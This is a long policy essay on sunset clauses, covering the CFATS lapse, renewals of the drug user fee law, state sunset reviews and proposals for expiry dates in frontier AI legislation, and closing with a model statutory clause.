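By June 2026 CISA had not assessed how the lapse had affected security. GAO asked for the old inspection records and found that CISA no longer kept them in a usable form. When CFATS ended, the government stopped collecting the information needed to tell whether companies would protect their chemicals without a rule, as Paul expected they would. An absence of attacks wouldn't show this either, because such attacks were already rare.

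### Why Congress keeps renewing drug fees

Most people in the chemical industry felt no immediate loss when CFATS ended, but the drug industry would feel the end of the 1992 user fee law within weeks. Companies now pay more than $4 million to submit an application with clinical data, and the various fees cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. If the law lapsed for long, the FDA would have to lay off reviewers, and companies would wait longer to sell their products. The FDA and the companies therefore lobby for renewal, along with patients' groups that want new treatments.

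Congress has been late in renewing the law only once. The first version expired on September 30, 1997, and President Clinton did not sign its replacement until November 21, but Congress backdated the fees to October 1. In 2022, Congress renewed the law on the last possible day, after the FDA's commissioner warned that staff could lose their jobs.

Nobody wants the law to lapse, so the renewal bill is a good place to make other changes to drug regulation, and Congress has done so in most renewals.

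| Renewal | Examples of what Congress changed in the same law |
|---|---|
| 1997 | The FDA may approve a drug on one good trial plus supporting evidence |
| 2002 | Fees may pay for some safety monitoring after approval |
| 2007 | The FDA may order safety studies and new warnings for drugs already on sale, and companies must publish more trial results |
| 2012 | Faster development for "breakthrough" drugs; wider duties to warn of shortages |
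| 2017 | Companies must test some adult cancer drugs in children |
| 2022 | Very little; Congress passed reforms to accelerated approval separately, three months later |

The 2007 changes are the best example of a renewal working as supporters of sunset clauses hope. Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx three years earlier had shown how little the FDA could demand once a drug was on the market. Congress might have acted without the deadline, but the deadline guaranteed that a drug bill would pass that year, and reformers could attach their proposals to it.

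The disadvantage is that the FDA works out much of each renewal with the companies it regulates. Before the law expires, FDA officials meet industry trade associations and agree on the fees and on what the FDA will do in return, such as how quickly it will review applications. The FDA then sends the package to Congress, which can change it but has little time, and any change risks upsetting an agreement that the FDA's payroll depends on. Since 2007 the FDA has had to publish minutes of these meetings and consult patient and consumer groups, but those groups still do not take part in the main negotiations.

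In *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act: Much More Than User Fees* (2022), Aaron Mitchell, Niti Trivedi and Peter Bach argued that successive renewals had given the drug industry many things it wanted, including looser standards of evidence and a larger role in how the FDA works. Some of those changes also helped patients get drugs sooner, so the industry's support doesn't prove they were mistakes. Still, the regulator enters the talks needing a deal, and the industry knows this. The review deadlines that may have led to some hurried approvals were part of the same bargain.

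### A cybersecurity law with four expiry dates

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily tell each other or the government about attacks and weaknesses in software. A company that follows the act's rules is protected from lawsuits and exempt from antitrust law, and the government must keep its commercial information confidential, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Lawyers often call the act "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency with the same initials.

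Congress gave the act a ten-year term. Legislators were making progress on a replacement when the act lapsed on October 1, 2025, the same day federal funding ran out. The deal that reopened the government six weeks later revived the act until January 30, 2026. It lapsed again for a few days until February 3, when President Trump signed an extension to September 30 that applied retroactively from the original expiry date. In September a stopgap funding law extended the act to December 11, 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes Paul, who now chairs the Senate committee responsible, as the main obstacle to a longer renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he wants any long-term version to include a provision on free speech. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress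 to extend the act through 2035 in the annual defence bill, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

Each short extension adds another deadline at which the law could lapse by accident. If each renewal has a 5% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the law, the chance of at least one lapse over four deadlines is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. Congress missed two of the first three deadlines for this act, a much higher failure rate than 5%.

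There is little evidence that the lapses did much damage. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) says that the first one seems to have had a limited effect on sharing, but gives no figures. Companies had good reason to expect Congress to restore the protections, and they already had contracts and working relationships with their sharing partners. A lapse of several years could have a larger effect, because lawyers may accept a six-week gap but not an indefinite one. Industry groups told House leaders in July 2026 that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse that helps companies and agencies find and fix software weaknesses quickly.

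The February extension changed only the act's expiry date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026). Companies must therefore plan around a law that might lapse and whose definitions still date from 2015.

The September stopgap did the same for the fees that chemical companies pay the Environmental Protection Agency to review new chemicals. Both chambers had held hearings early in 2026 on amending the underlying law. With an election approaching, Congress postponed the amendments and extended the fees to December 11, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Putting an expiring law in a funding bill usually keeps it in force, but it also ties the law to disputes over the rest of the budget, which is how the cybersecurity act lapsed.

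### Sunset reviews in the states

In 1976, after a campaign by the citizens' group Common Cause, Colorado passed the first general sunset law. Licensing boards and other agencies would end on a fixed schedule unless the legislature reviewed them and voted to keep them. By the early 1980s, 36 states had similar laws. Richard Kearney's survey *Sunset* (1990) found that about a dozen of those states had since repealed or suspended theirs.

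In its first round of sunset reviews, Colorado reportedly spent more than $200,000 reviewing 13 agencies and abolished three small boards, saving less than $10,000 a year. An early count by Common Cause found that states had ended roughly one in five of the agencies they reviewed, but most of those they ended were minor. Members of a licensed trade have a strong interest in defending their board because it keeps out competitors, while each customer would gain only a little from abolishing it. In *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (2015), Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in forty years of a state ending the licensing of an occupation. Some of those states later brought the licence back.

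Ending a rule after a review can also turn out badly. Colorado used its sunset process in the early 1980s to abolish the board that licensed funeral directors. In 2023, investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at a funeral home in Penrose, and the state brought licensing back the next year. Licensing might not have stopped the people responsible, and forty years without it may have saved customers money. But the case shows that harm can appear decades after a rule ends, well after any review a legislature is likely to schedule.

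Good sunset reviews often change agencies without abolishing them, so the number abolished understates their effect. Texas, which passed its sunset law in 1977, has a permanent commission of ten legislators and two members of the public, with its own staff. It usually examines each agency every 12 years. The agency first writes a self-assessment, the staff investigate and publish recommendations, and the commission holds a public hearing before it proposes a bill. Texas has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred about 50 more. Most agencies survive with changes, such as more public members on a licensing board or better handling of complaints.

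The Texas commission estimates that its work has saved the state far more than it cost, but it is judging its own results, and some of the changes might have happened anyway. Comparing spending in states with and without sunset laws would not show whether the laws save money, because the states that kept them may already have been the most inclined to cut spending. The better argument for the Texas system is that it requires someone with no stake in an agency to examine it closely and publish the findings.

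Even Texas has come close to losing an agency by accident. In 2017 legislators ended their regular session without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, had held back the bill to force a special session on other subjects, including a law on which toilets transgender people could use. The governor called the session, and legislators renewed the board that summer. As with CFATS, the dispute had almost nothing to do with the agency's performance. Without renewal, the board would still not have closed immediately, because Texas gives an abolished agency a year to wind up its affairs.

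### What researchers have found about temporary laws

Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) is the best-known defence of laws that expire. He argues that legislators often act when they know little about a problem, sometimes just after a disaster that makes the danger seem larger than it is. A temporary law lets them act at once and decide again when they know more. It also means that supporters must win a vote to keep the law, rather than opponents having to win one to end it. The drawback is a second round of legislating and lobbying.

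A simple inequality shows when that price is worth paying. Suppose a new law has a probability *q* of being bad, and that keeping a bad law would do harm *L*. Let *s* be the chance that the expiry date leads legislators to end or repair a bad law that would otherwise have stayed. A good law is worth *G*, but has a chance *r* of lapsing by accident, and the second vote costs *c*. The temporary version is better if

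*q* × *s* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *r* × *G* + *c*

In an invented example, *L* and *G* are 100, *q* is 30%, *r* is 10% and *c* is 2. If the review catches half of all bad laws, the left side is 15 and the right side is 9, so the sunset clause is worth having. If it catches one in ten, the left side falls to 3 and the clause does more harm than good. The result depends heavily on *s*, the quality of the review.

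Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov's *Temporary Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* (2018) examines temporary laws passed by Israel's parliament. It found that legislators usually did not do what the theory predicts, which is to collect evidence while a law is in force and use it when they decide on renewal. Israel's parliament has one chamber and a different committee system, so the results may not apply directly to Congress. But the American cases give no reason to think that an expiry date leads to an evaluation without a separate requirement to carry one out.

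Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws. An experimental law applies a rule for a limited time to some of the people or places it might eventually cover. Legislators decide beforehand what they want to learn and how they will judge the result, then extend the rule to everyone, change it or drop it. The Gujarat audit experiment had much the same design and produced better evidence than any of the renewals described here, because some factories stayed under the old rules. CFATS, by contrast, applied to all high-risk plants at once and ended for all of them at the same time.

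The usual objection to experimental laws is that they treat similar people differently, which can breach guarantees of equal treatment. Ranchordás thinks this can be acceptable if the experiment is temporary and proportionate, and lawmakers are likely to learn something from it. France amended its constitution in 2003 to allow such laws. Experimental laws are harder to design when they cover only a few companies, because there may be no suitable comparison group.

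### Conditions for a useful renewal

A review has to finish early enough for legislators to use it. The FDA must send Congress its recommendations for the next fee law by January 15, 2027, more than eight months before the current law expires. Texas staff publish their findings before the legislature meets. The day before CFATS was due to expire, its supporters were still asking for a vote without debate, and the only choices left were to renew the programme unchanged or let it lapse.

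Renewal also needs a guaranteed vote, so that one person cannot hold it up to get something else. Congress has sometimes guaranteed such votes, for example on trade agreements, with rules that limit debate and prohibit amendments. A sunset clause could require a vote of this kind within a fixed number of days after the review. Legislators could still reject the law, but only by an open majority vote. But a ban on amendments would have kept the 2007 drug safety reforms out of the fee law, so the guaranteed vote would work better as a fallback when negotiations fail.

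It is harder to decide how disruptive a lapse should be. The threat of layoffs pushes Congress to renew the drug fee law, but it also gives the companies more leverage in negotiations. A milder lapse does less damage if it happens by accident, but it also puts less pressure on Congress to act. Section 702, the law under which American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications, expired in June 2026, but existing court orders allow collection to continue until March 17, 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026) reports testimony from the director of national intelligence that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. By late November, Congress had still not renewed the law. For a safety rule, a wind-down of several months seems a better risk than an abrupt end, provided that the regulator must keep collecting data and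 preserve what it already has.

Legislators can also give the parts of a law different expiry dates. Paul objected to the cost of CFATS's regulations and its overlap with other programmes. The watchlist checks cost CISA about $500,000 a year and plants had no other way to do them, but they ended with the rest of CFATS because they depended on the same legal authority.

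## Sunset clauses in AI law

Frontier AI can change enormously in three years, whereas chemical plants changed little between renewals of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). An AI rule may be out of date almost as soon as companies have learned to follow it, so the argument for sunset clauses is stronger in AI than in most industries. But an accidental lapse is also more dangerous, since models could be far more capable by the time legislators restored the rule.

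### The case for expiry

Dickinson and Frazier begin by arguing that statutes are hard to repeal. Companies reorganise around a new law, and people whose work depends on it gain a stake in keeping it, so even a badly drafted law can survive through inertia. A law can also have effects well beyond the place that passed it. California's furniture flammability rule in effect became a national standard, and it put possibly toxic flame retardants into homes across the country before people understood the health risks. Frontier AI laws could spread in the same way, since a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for California.

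Early rules also tend to rest on assumptions that soon stop being true. Roger Cochetti, a former technology executive, writes in The Hill's *The inherent paradox of AI regulation* that a major question for car regulators in 1915 was how cars should behave around horses. Those regulators could not have written sensible rules about parking lots or passing lanes. Cochetti wants every AI rule to expire after a few years. The assumptions behind the 10^26 computing threshold have already begun to go out of date.

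Dickinson and Frazier think having to justify each renewal would make legislators check whether a documentation or audit duty reduces risk or only produces paperwork. At present they often can't tell. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, criticizes many state AI laws for having no sunset clause and for doing too little to gather data on whether they work. One example is a proposal in Utah and Washington to make companion chatbots remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to a machine. Nobody knows whether the reminders help, and users may learn to ignore them along with more important warnings.

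Frazier suggests in the earlier Harvard essay that legislators and the public may accept a bolder law if they know when it will end. Frazier mainly has emergencies in mind, but a legislator who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe might likewise support three years of audits while opposing permanent ones.

### The objections

The most familiar danger of sunset clauses is that a good rule lapses for reasons unrelated to its merits, as CFATS did. Supporters of the clauses can reply that the way legislatures schedule votes is to blame, and that a grace period would prevent most accidental lapses.

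Companies may also invest less in complying with a rule that might soon expire. Suppose a developer could protect its model weights by building a secure computing centre for $60 million. If it expects the law to last ten years, the centre costs $6 million for each year of compliance. If it expects three years, the centre costs $20 million a year, and a cheaper temporary fix looks more attractive. Auditors have the same problem, because an expert who leaves a laboratory to start an audit firm needs to believe it will still have clients in the fourth year. Frazier concedes that a vague clause leaves companies guessing, but thinks that clear criteria and properly funded evaluators would solve this. These would help companies predict the result of a review, but would be of little use if legislators then ignored it, as Israel's parliament often did.

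Dickinson and Frazier present expiry as a protection against regulatory capture. It probably is one when a rule favours established companies, because they then have to defend it in public. But when a rule burdens those companies, the renewal vote gives their lobbyists a second chance to weaken it, and the companies may well be richer by then. Few members of the public will follow a renewal debate about a disaster that hasn't happened.

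The rule may also never be reviewed. Frazier accepts that legislators can win over opponents by promising an honest review, but that the temporary law can still become permanent if the political mood changes or the evaluation leaves out something important. This weakens the political argument for expiry, because opponents who have seen it happen will not trust the next promise.

Renewal can become routine, as in Utah, which puts end dates on many of its programmes. A version of the Utah Legislature's *Sunset and Repeal Date Amendments* (2026) extended more than a dozen of these dates at once, many by ten years, including those for a committee on weeds, another on newborn hearing tests, and a law limiting lawsuits against doctors. The bill was amended again before the governor signed it in March 2026 (BillSponsor, *Utah Senate Bill 12*, 2026). Committees may have examined each programme beforehand,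 but in the final vote legislators could not keep the hearing-test committee while ending the limits on lawsuits.

A harder problem is that a rule against rare disasters may be unable to meet Dickinson and Frazier's standard for renewal. Suppose a rule halves the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, from 2% to 1%. The chance of three catastrophe-free years is about 94% without the rule (0.98^3) and about 97% with it (0.99^3), so three quiet years are almost as likely whether or not the rule works. Opponents could call the danger imaginary and supporters could credit the rule, but the record would provide little evidence for either view. The underlying danger might also have grown during those years.

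Legislators would need to look at other evidence, such as near misses and weaknesses that auditors found and developers repaired. Such evidence is a fairer test of a safety rule, but somebody has to start collecting it when the rule takes effect.

Dickinson and Frazier doubt that legislators will do the work sunset clauses require. Lawmakers, they write, would have to pay for evaluators, commission studies, and explain changes that might look like backtracking, while voters reward visible action. That doubt is one reason they prefer to rely on the courts. If they are right, a sunset clause is a risky remedy, since it depends on the same legislators acting carefully by a fixed date.

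### A rough comparison

The earlier inequality for temporary laws can be adapted to rules that go out of date. Some letters now have different meanings, and the numbers are again invented. Let

- *p* be the chance that a rule is obsolete when its expiry date arrives;
- *r* be the chance that legislators would repeal an obsolete rule even if it were permanent;
- *s* be the chance that they renew a rule that is still good;
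- *C* be the cost of keeping a bad rule;
- *L* be the loss from ending a good one.

A permanent rule does harm if it becomes obsolete and nobody repeals it, which gives an expected cost of *p*(1 − *r*)*C*. A temporary rule does harm if it is still good and legislators fail to renew it, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)*L*. If obsolete rules always lapse, expiry is better when

*p*(1 − *r*)*C* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)*L*

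With *p* = 0.6, *r* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.8, the left side is 0.54*C* and the right side is 0.08*L*, so expiry is better unless *L* is more than 6.75 times *C*. The table shows how that limit changes when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Expiry wins unless *L* exceeds |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 6.75 × *C* |
| Legislators renew good rules 95% of the time instead of 80% | 27 × *C* |
| They repeal half of obsolete permanent rules instead of a tenth | 3.75 × *C* |
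| Only 30% of rules are obsolete at expiry instead of 60% | 1.9 × *C* |
| Half of obsolete rules get renewed anyway | 3 × *C* |

The last row drops the assumption that obsolete rules always lapse. That assumption favors sunset clauses, since legislatures often renew rules automatically. The second row suggests that legislators can greatly improve a sunset clause by making a good rule less likely to lapse by accident.

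For ordinary consumer rules, *L* may be only a few times *C*, and expiry looks sensible on the original numbers. For catastrophic risks, *L* could be enormous. Suppose an obsolete set of AI reporting and audit duties costs $100 million a year. Expiry is then better only if losing a good set would cost less than $675 million a year. Good rules that cut the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would prevent an expected $1 billion of damage a year and should be permanent, but if the cut were only 0.01 points, they would prevent $100 million and should expire. Nobody can measure the effect of a reporting rule that precisely, so the formula can't determine whether a whole law should expire.

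A sunset clause makes much more sense for a numerical threshold, which is very likely to become obsolete, than for a duty to report serious incidents. The reporting duty costs little, is unlikely to become obsolete, and provides the evidence for changing the rest of the law.

A rule can also be out of date because it is too weak, but under the formula everybody would be better off without an obsolete rule. The 10^26 threshold misses some of the most capable models. If it lapsed, those models would be no better regulated, and the models above the threshold would no longer be covered. In such a case, the expiry date helps only if it leads legislators to write a better rule.

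The case for expiry will probably weaken over time as compliance becomes easier. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, published by LawAI, argues that AI will do more and more compliance work, such as testing models, watching for incidents and filing reports. If AI cut *C* by 90%, the loss at which a permanent rule becomes the better choice would also fall by 90%. The reduction would be smaller for rules whose main burden is delay.

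### Utah's temporary AI office

Utah has already renewed an AI law once. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) took effect on May 1, 2024, with a repeal date one year later. The act created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a "learning laboratory", in which companies can test AI products under temporary relief from state rules. It also required businesses to tell customers who asked that they were dealing with AI, and required members of licensed professions, such as psychologists, to disclose it without being asked.

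Utah's repeal date applied only to the chapter containing the office and the laboratory that study AI rules. The disclosure duties were in a different part of the state code and had no end date. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* describes the whole act as temporary, an easy mistake because one bill contained both parts.

In March 2025, before the act was a year old, the governor signed the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), which moved the repeal date to July 1, 2027 and changed nothing else. When legislators voted, they could have had at most one annual report from the office.

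The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) also changed the disclosure duties. Professionals have to disclose their use of AI without being asked only in "high-risk" interactions, such as when the AI collects health data or gives legal advice that someone might rely on for an important decision. Otherwise, a customer has to ask clearly whether they are dealing with AI. A company is safe from penalties if its AI identifies itself as AI at the start of the interaction and throughout. Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2025) still lists the chapter on the state's AI policy office for repeal, but not the disclosure duties.

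Within a year, Utah had narrowed the part of its law that was meant to be permanent and extended the temporary part unchanged. This is some evidence against the claim that statutes are hard to revise, though it is only one case. The approaching deadline may also have helped the disclosure changes pass, since the same bill extended the office's life.

The office's first agreement to relax rules for a company involved a mental health chatbot for students. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, that agreement and the office's talks with interested groups helped shape a 2025 law on such chatbots. The law prohibits suppliers from selling users' identifiable health information and requires them to disclose advertising. Advocates of experimental laws recommend using temporary trials in this way to inform lasting rules.

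Utah legislators did not change the July 2027 repeal date in their 2026 session. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) requires the office to audit companies in the programme regularly and to tell legislators each year about the agreements it has signed. It also lets the office extend a 12-month agreement twice instead of once. A company that signs in early 2027 could therefore have an agreement that lasts until early 2030, well after the law behind it is due to end. The chapter, as printed in Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), makes no provision for agreements that outlast it.

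Other rules can depend on a temporary office. A Utah frontier-model bill that failed in 2026 would have required companies to send incident reports to the AI office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). That office needed another vote to stay open beyond the following summer.

Utah legislators' next regular chance to renew the office is the session that starts in January 2027. Zach Boyd, who runs the office, appeared in September 2026 before the committee that receives its yearly reports. KSL's *Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI* reports that Boyd saw no need yet for a state plan against human extinction, but suggested that lawmakers consider protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report their models' capabilities. Boyd also said that nobody knew whether companies had disclosed all the recent hacking incidents.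 An evaluator judging whether AI rules work would also have difficulty knowing whether companies had disclosed every incident.

### Expiry dates in two federal proposals

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would end its federal testing programme seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Its evidence requirement is much better than Utah's, because the Energy Department would have to update its plan for permanent oversight every year, giving legislators about six updates before they had to vote. The plan would also have to account for improvements in training efficiency. But the department would be reporting on its own programme, and the plan would not have to cover what the programme cost developers or whether it prevented any harm.

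Seven years is also a long time to keep a threshold of 10^26 operations. If training efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, the computing needed for a given level of ability would fall by a factor of 6^7, or about 280,000, before the programme expired. That trend can't be relied on to last seven years, but even a far slower one would leave the threshold badly out of date.

The drafting also has a gap. The expiry date applies to "the program", but the ban on releasing a model without taking part in the programme is in a separate section with no expiry date. Under a literal reading, developers would have to take part in a programme that no longer existed after seven years. A court would probably treat the ban as having ended too, but Congress could avoid the argument by adding a sentence.

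Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Its best-known time limit applied to its preemption of state law. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. Large developers would instead have had federal duties, including a safety framework and an outside audit every six months.

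Accounts differ on which parts of the draft federal AI bill would have expired. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describe a three-year limit on preemption. But Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the federal transparency and audit duties would have ended at the same time unless Congress renewed them.

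A sunset clause that ends only federal preemption of state law has very different effects from one that ends the whole law. If only preemption expired and Congress did nothing, the federal duties would continue and states could add their own. Companies that disliked this would have to persuade Congress to act. If everything expired together, the federal audits would stop, leaving only the remaining state laws. Companies might then do best by preventing a vote, if they feared the federal rules more than the state ones.

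The draft also tests whether a time limit makes a proposal easier to pass. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. The three-year version had three Democrats among its six sponsors, and the shorter period and accompanying federal duties may have helped attract support. Unions, consumer groups and safety advocates still strongly opposed it. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that the industry would use the provision to challenge state laws in court.

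An expiry date doesn't answer that objection, because a court could strike down a state law in the first year. Opponents of preemption may care more about which laws it covers than about how long it lasts. Trahan's later version would spare the stricter state laws.

### Alternatives to a full sunset

A scheduled review can correct a rule without putting it at risk of expiring. Frazier cites the economist Joseph Aldy, who recommends that an agency issuing an important rule explain how it will later reassess it. Such reviews sometimes find savings. The US Labor Department saved manufacturers about $2.5 billion over five years by aligning its labels for hazardous chemicals with the international standard. However, agencies and legislatures face no consequences for ignoring a review, and many reviews have changed nothing.

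Letting a regulator adjust the 10^26 threshold would keep it current without an expiry date. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed private evaluators, favours a related approach in which the law sets a lasting standard of adequate protection against catastrophic risk and evaluators keep improving their tests. Fathom has an interest in this design, but the design does separate the standard that should last from tests that will become outdated. However, unless the law also required a review, nobody would have to reconsider whether the evaluators were any good or whether the standard meant anything in practice.

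A sunrise clause might have helped in California, where the privacy agency fell behind its legal deadlines for writing rules and a court delayed their enforcement. Frazier suggests the duties could have waited until the agency had hired enough staff. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes a version called an automatability trigger, under which an AI rule takes effect only once AI can do enough of the compliance work to bring the cost below a set level. This would particularly help small companies, which find compliance hardest to afford.

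An automatability trigger, which delays a rule until AI can handle compliance, could be dangerous when the rule addresses catastrophic risks. An AI system that can run safety tests and monitor for attacks without help may also be able to carry out some of those attacks, so the rule might take effect only after the danger had arrived. Someone would also have to decide when AI was good enough at compliance, and the companies the rule was about to bind would have the best evidence. The trigger seems better suited to paperwork, such as detailed public summaries, than to incident reports.

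The most promising alternative is to make the core duties permanent and let only the details expire. For example, a developer would always have to report serious incidents, but the threshold, the audit timetable and the required contents of each report would lapse unless renewed. Legislators would still face a deadline, but missing it would do less harm.

A sunset clause could also extend the rules for a limited time if legislators have not voted on renewal. This removes most of the risk that the rules lapse by accident, though it lets legislators put off a decision. A single extension of fixed length keeps more pressure on them to decide than an unlimited one would.

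### A model clause

The following clause illustrates how a federal frontier AI law could combine these ideas. It assumes that the law's duties begin on January 1, 2028.

1. **Length.** The computing threshold, the audit timetable and the required contents of reports expire on January 1, 2031. The duties to report serious incidents, follow a safety framework, keep records and protect whistleblowers do not expire. Until 2031 the regulator may raise or lower the threshold after publishing its reasons.
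2. **Evidence.** From the first day, the regulator records every incident report, and every incident it learns of in some other way. It collects what each developer spends on each duty, what weaknesses auditors find, and whether the developer repairs them. It also tests a sample of models below the threshold for dangerous abilities.
3. **Reviewer.** GAO receives this evidence without company redactions and has its own budget for outside experts with no financial ties to developers. It publishes its findings by January 1, 2030, and Congress must vote on renewal by October 1 of that year.
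4. **Default.** If Congress renews the details, it sets a new expiry date. If it votes against renewal, they end on January 1, 2031. If it does not vote, they continue unchanged for one year and then end. In every case the core duties remain, and the regulator's latest threshold continues to decide which developers they cover.

The default's last sentence is there because a core duty is useless if nobody can tell who has it. If the threshold expired, developers could argue that the duty to report incidents no longer applied to anyone.

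A three-year sunset is a compromise. Yearly audits would produce only about two rounds of reports before GAO published its findings, which is little evidence for judging the audit system. But at OpenAI's recent pace, three years is about twelve generations of AI, far too long to leave a threshold fixed. The three-year term is tolerable because the regulator can adjust the threshold in the meantime.

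Suppose GAO reports in 2030 that audits cost each large developer $5 million a year and uncovered three serious security weaknesses, which the companies then fixed. It also reports that nobody has used the required public summaries, and that the threshold covered six of the ten models that tests showed to be dangerous. Congress would then have reasons to keep the audits, drop the summaries and lower the threshold, even without a count of catastrophes to rely on.

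If Congress were too divided to vote in October, companies would know by then that the same rules would apply throughout 2031. If the extra year raised the chance that a good rule survives from 80% to 95%, and the formula's other numbers stayed the same, expiry would be worth having unless the loss from ending a good rule were more than 27 times the loss from keeping a bad one. The loss from ending a rule that guards against catastrophic risks might exceed that limit, so the clause leaves incident reporting and the other core duties permanent.

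An independent reviewer is worth the expense, because a regulator evaluating its own programme would be tempted to treat the number of reports it received as evidence of success. A state could adopt the same design and have its own auditor do the review. New York's state comptroller found far more possible violations of the city's hiring-software law than the city's own department had.
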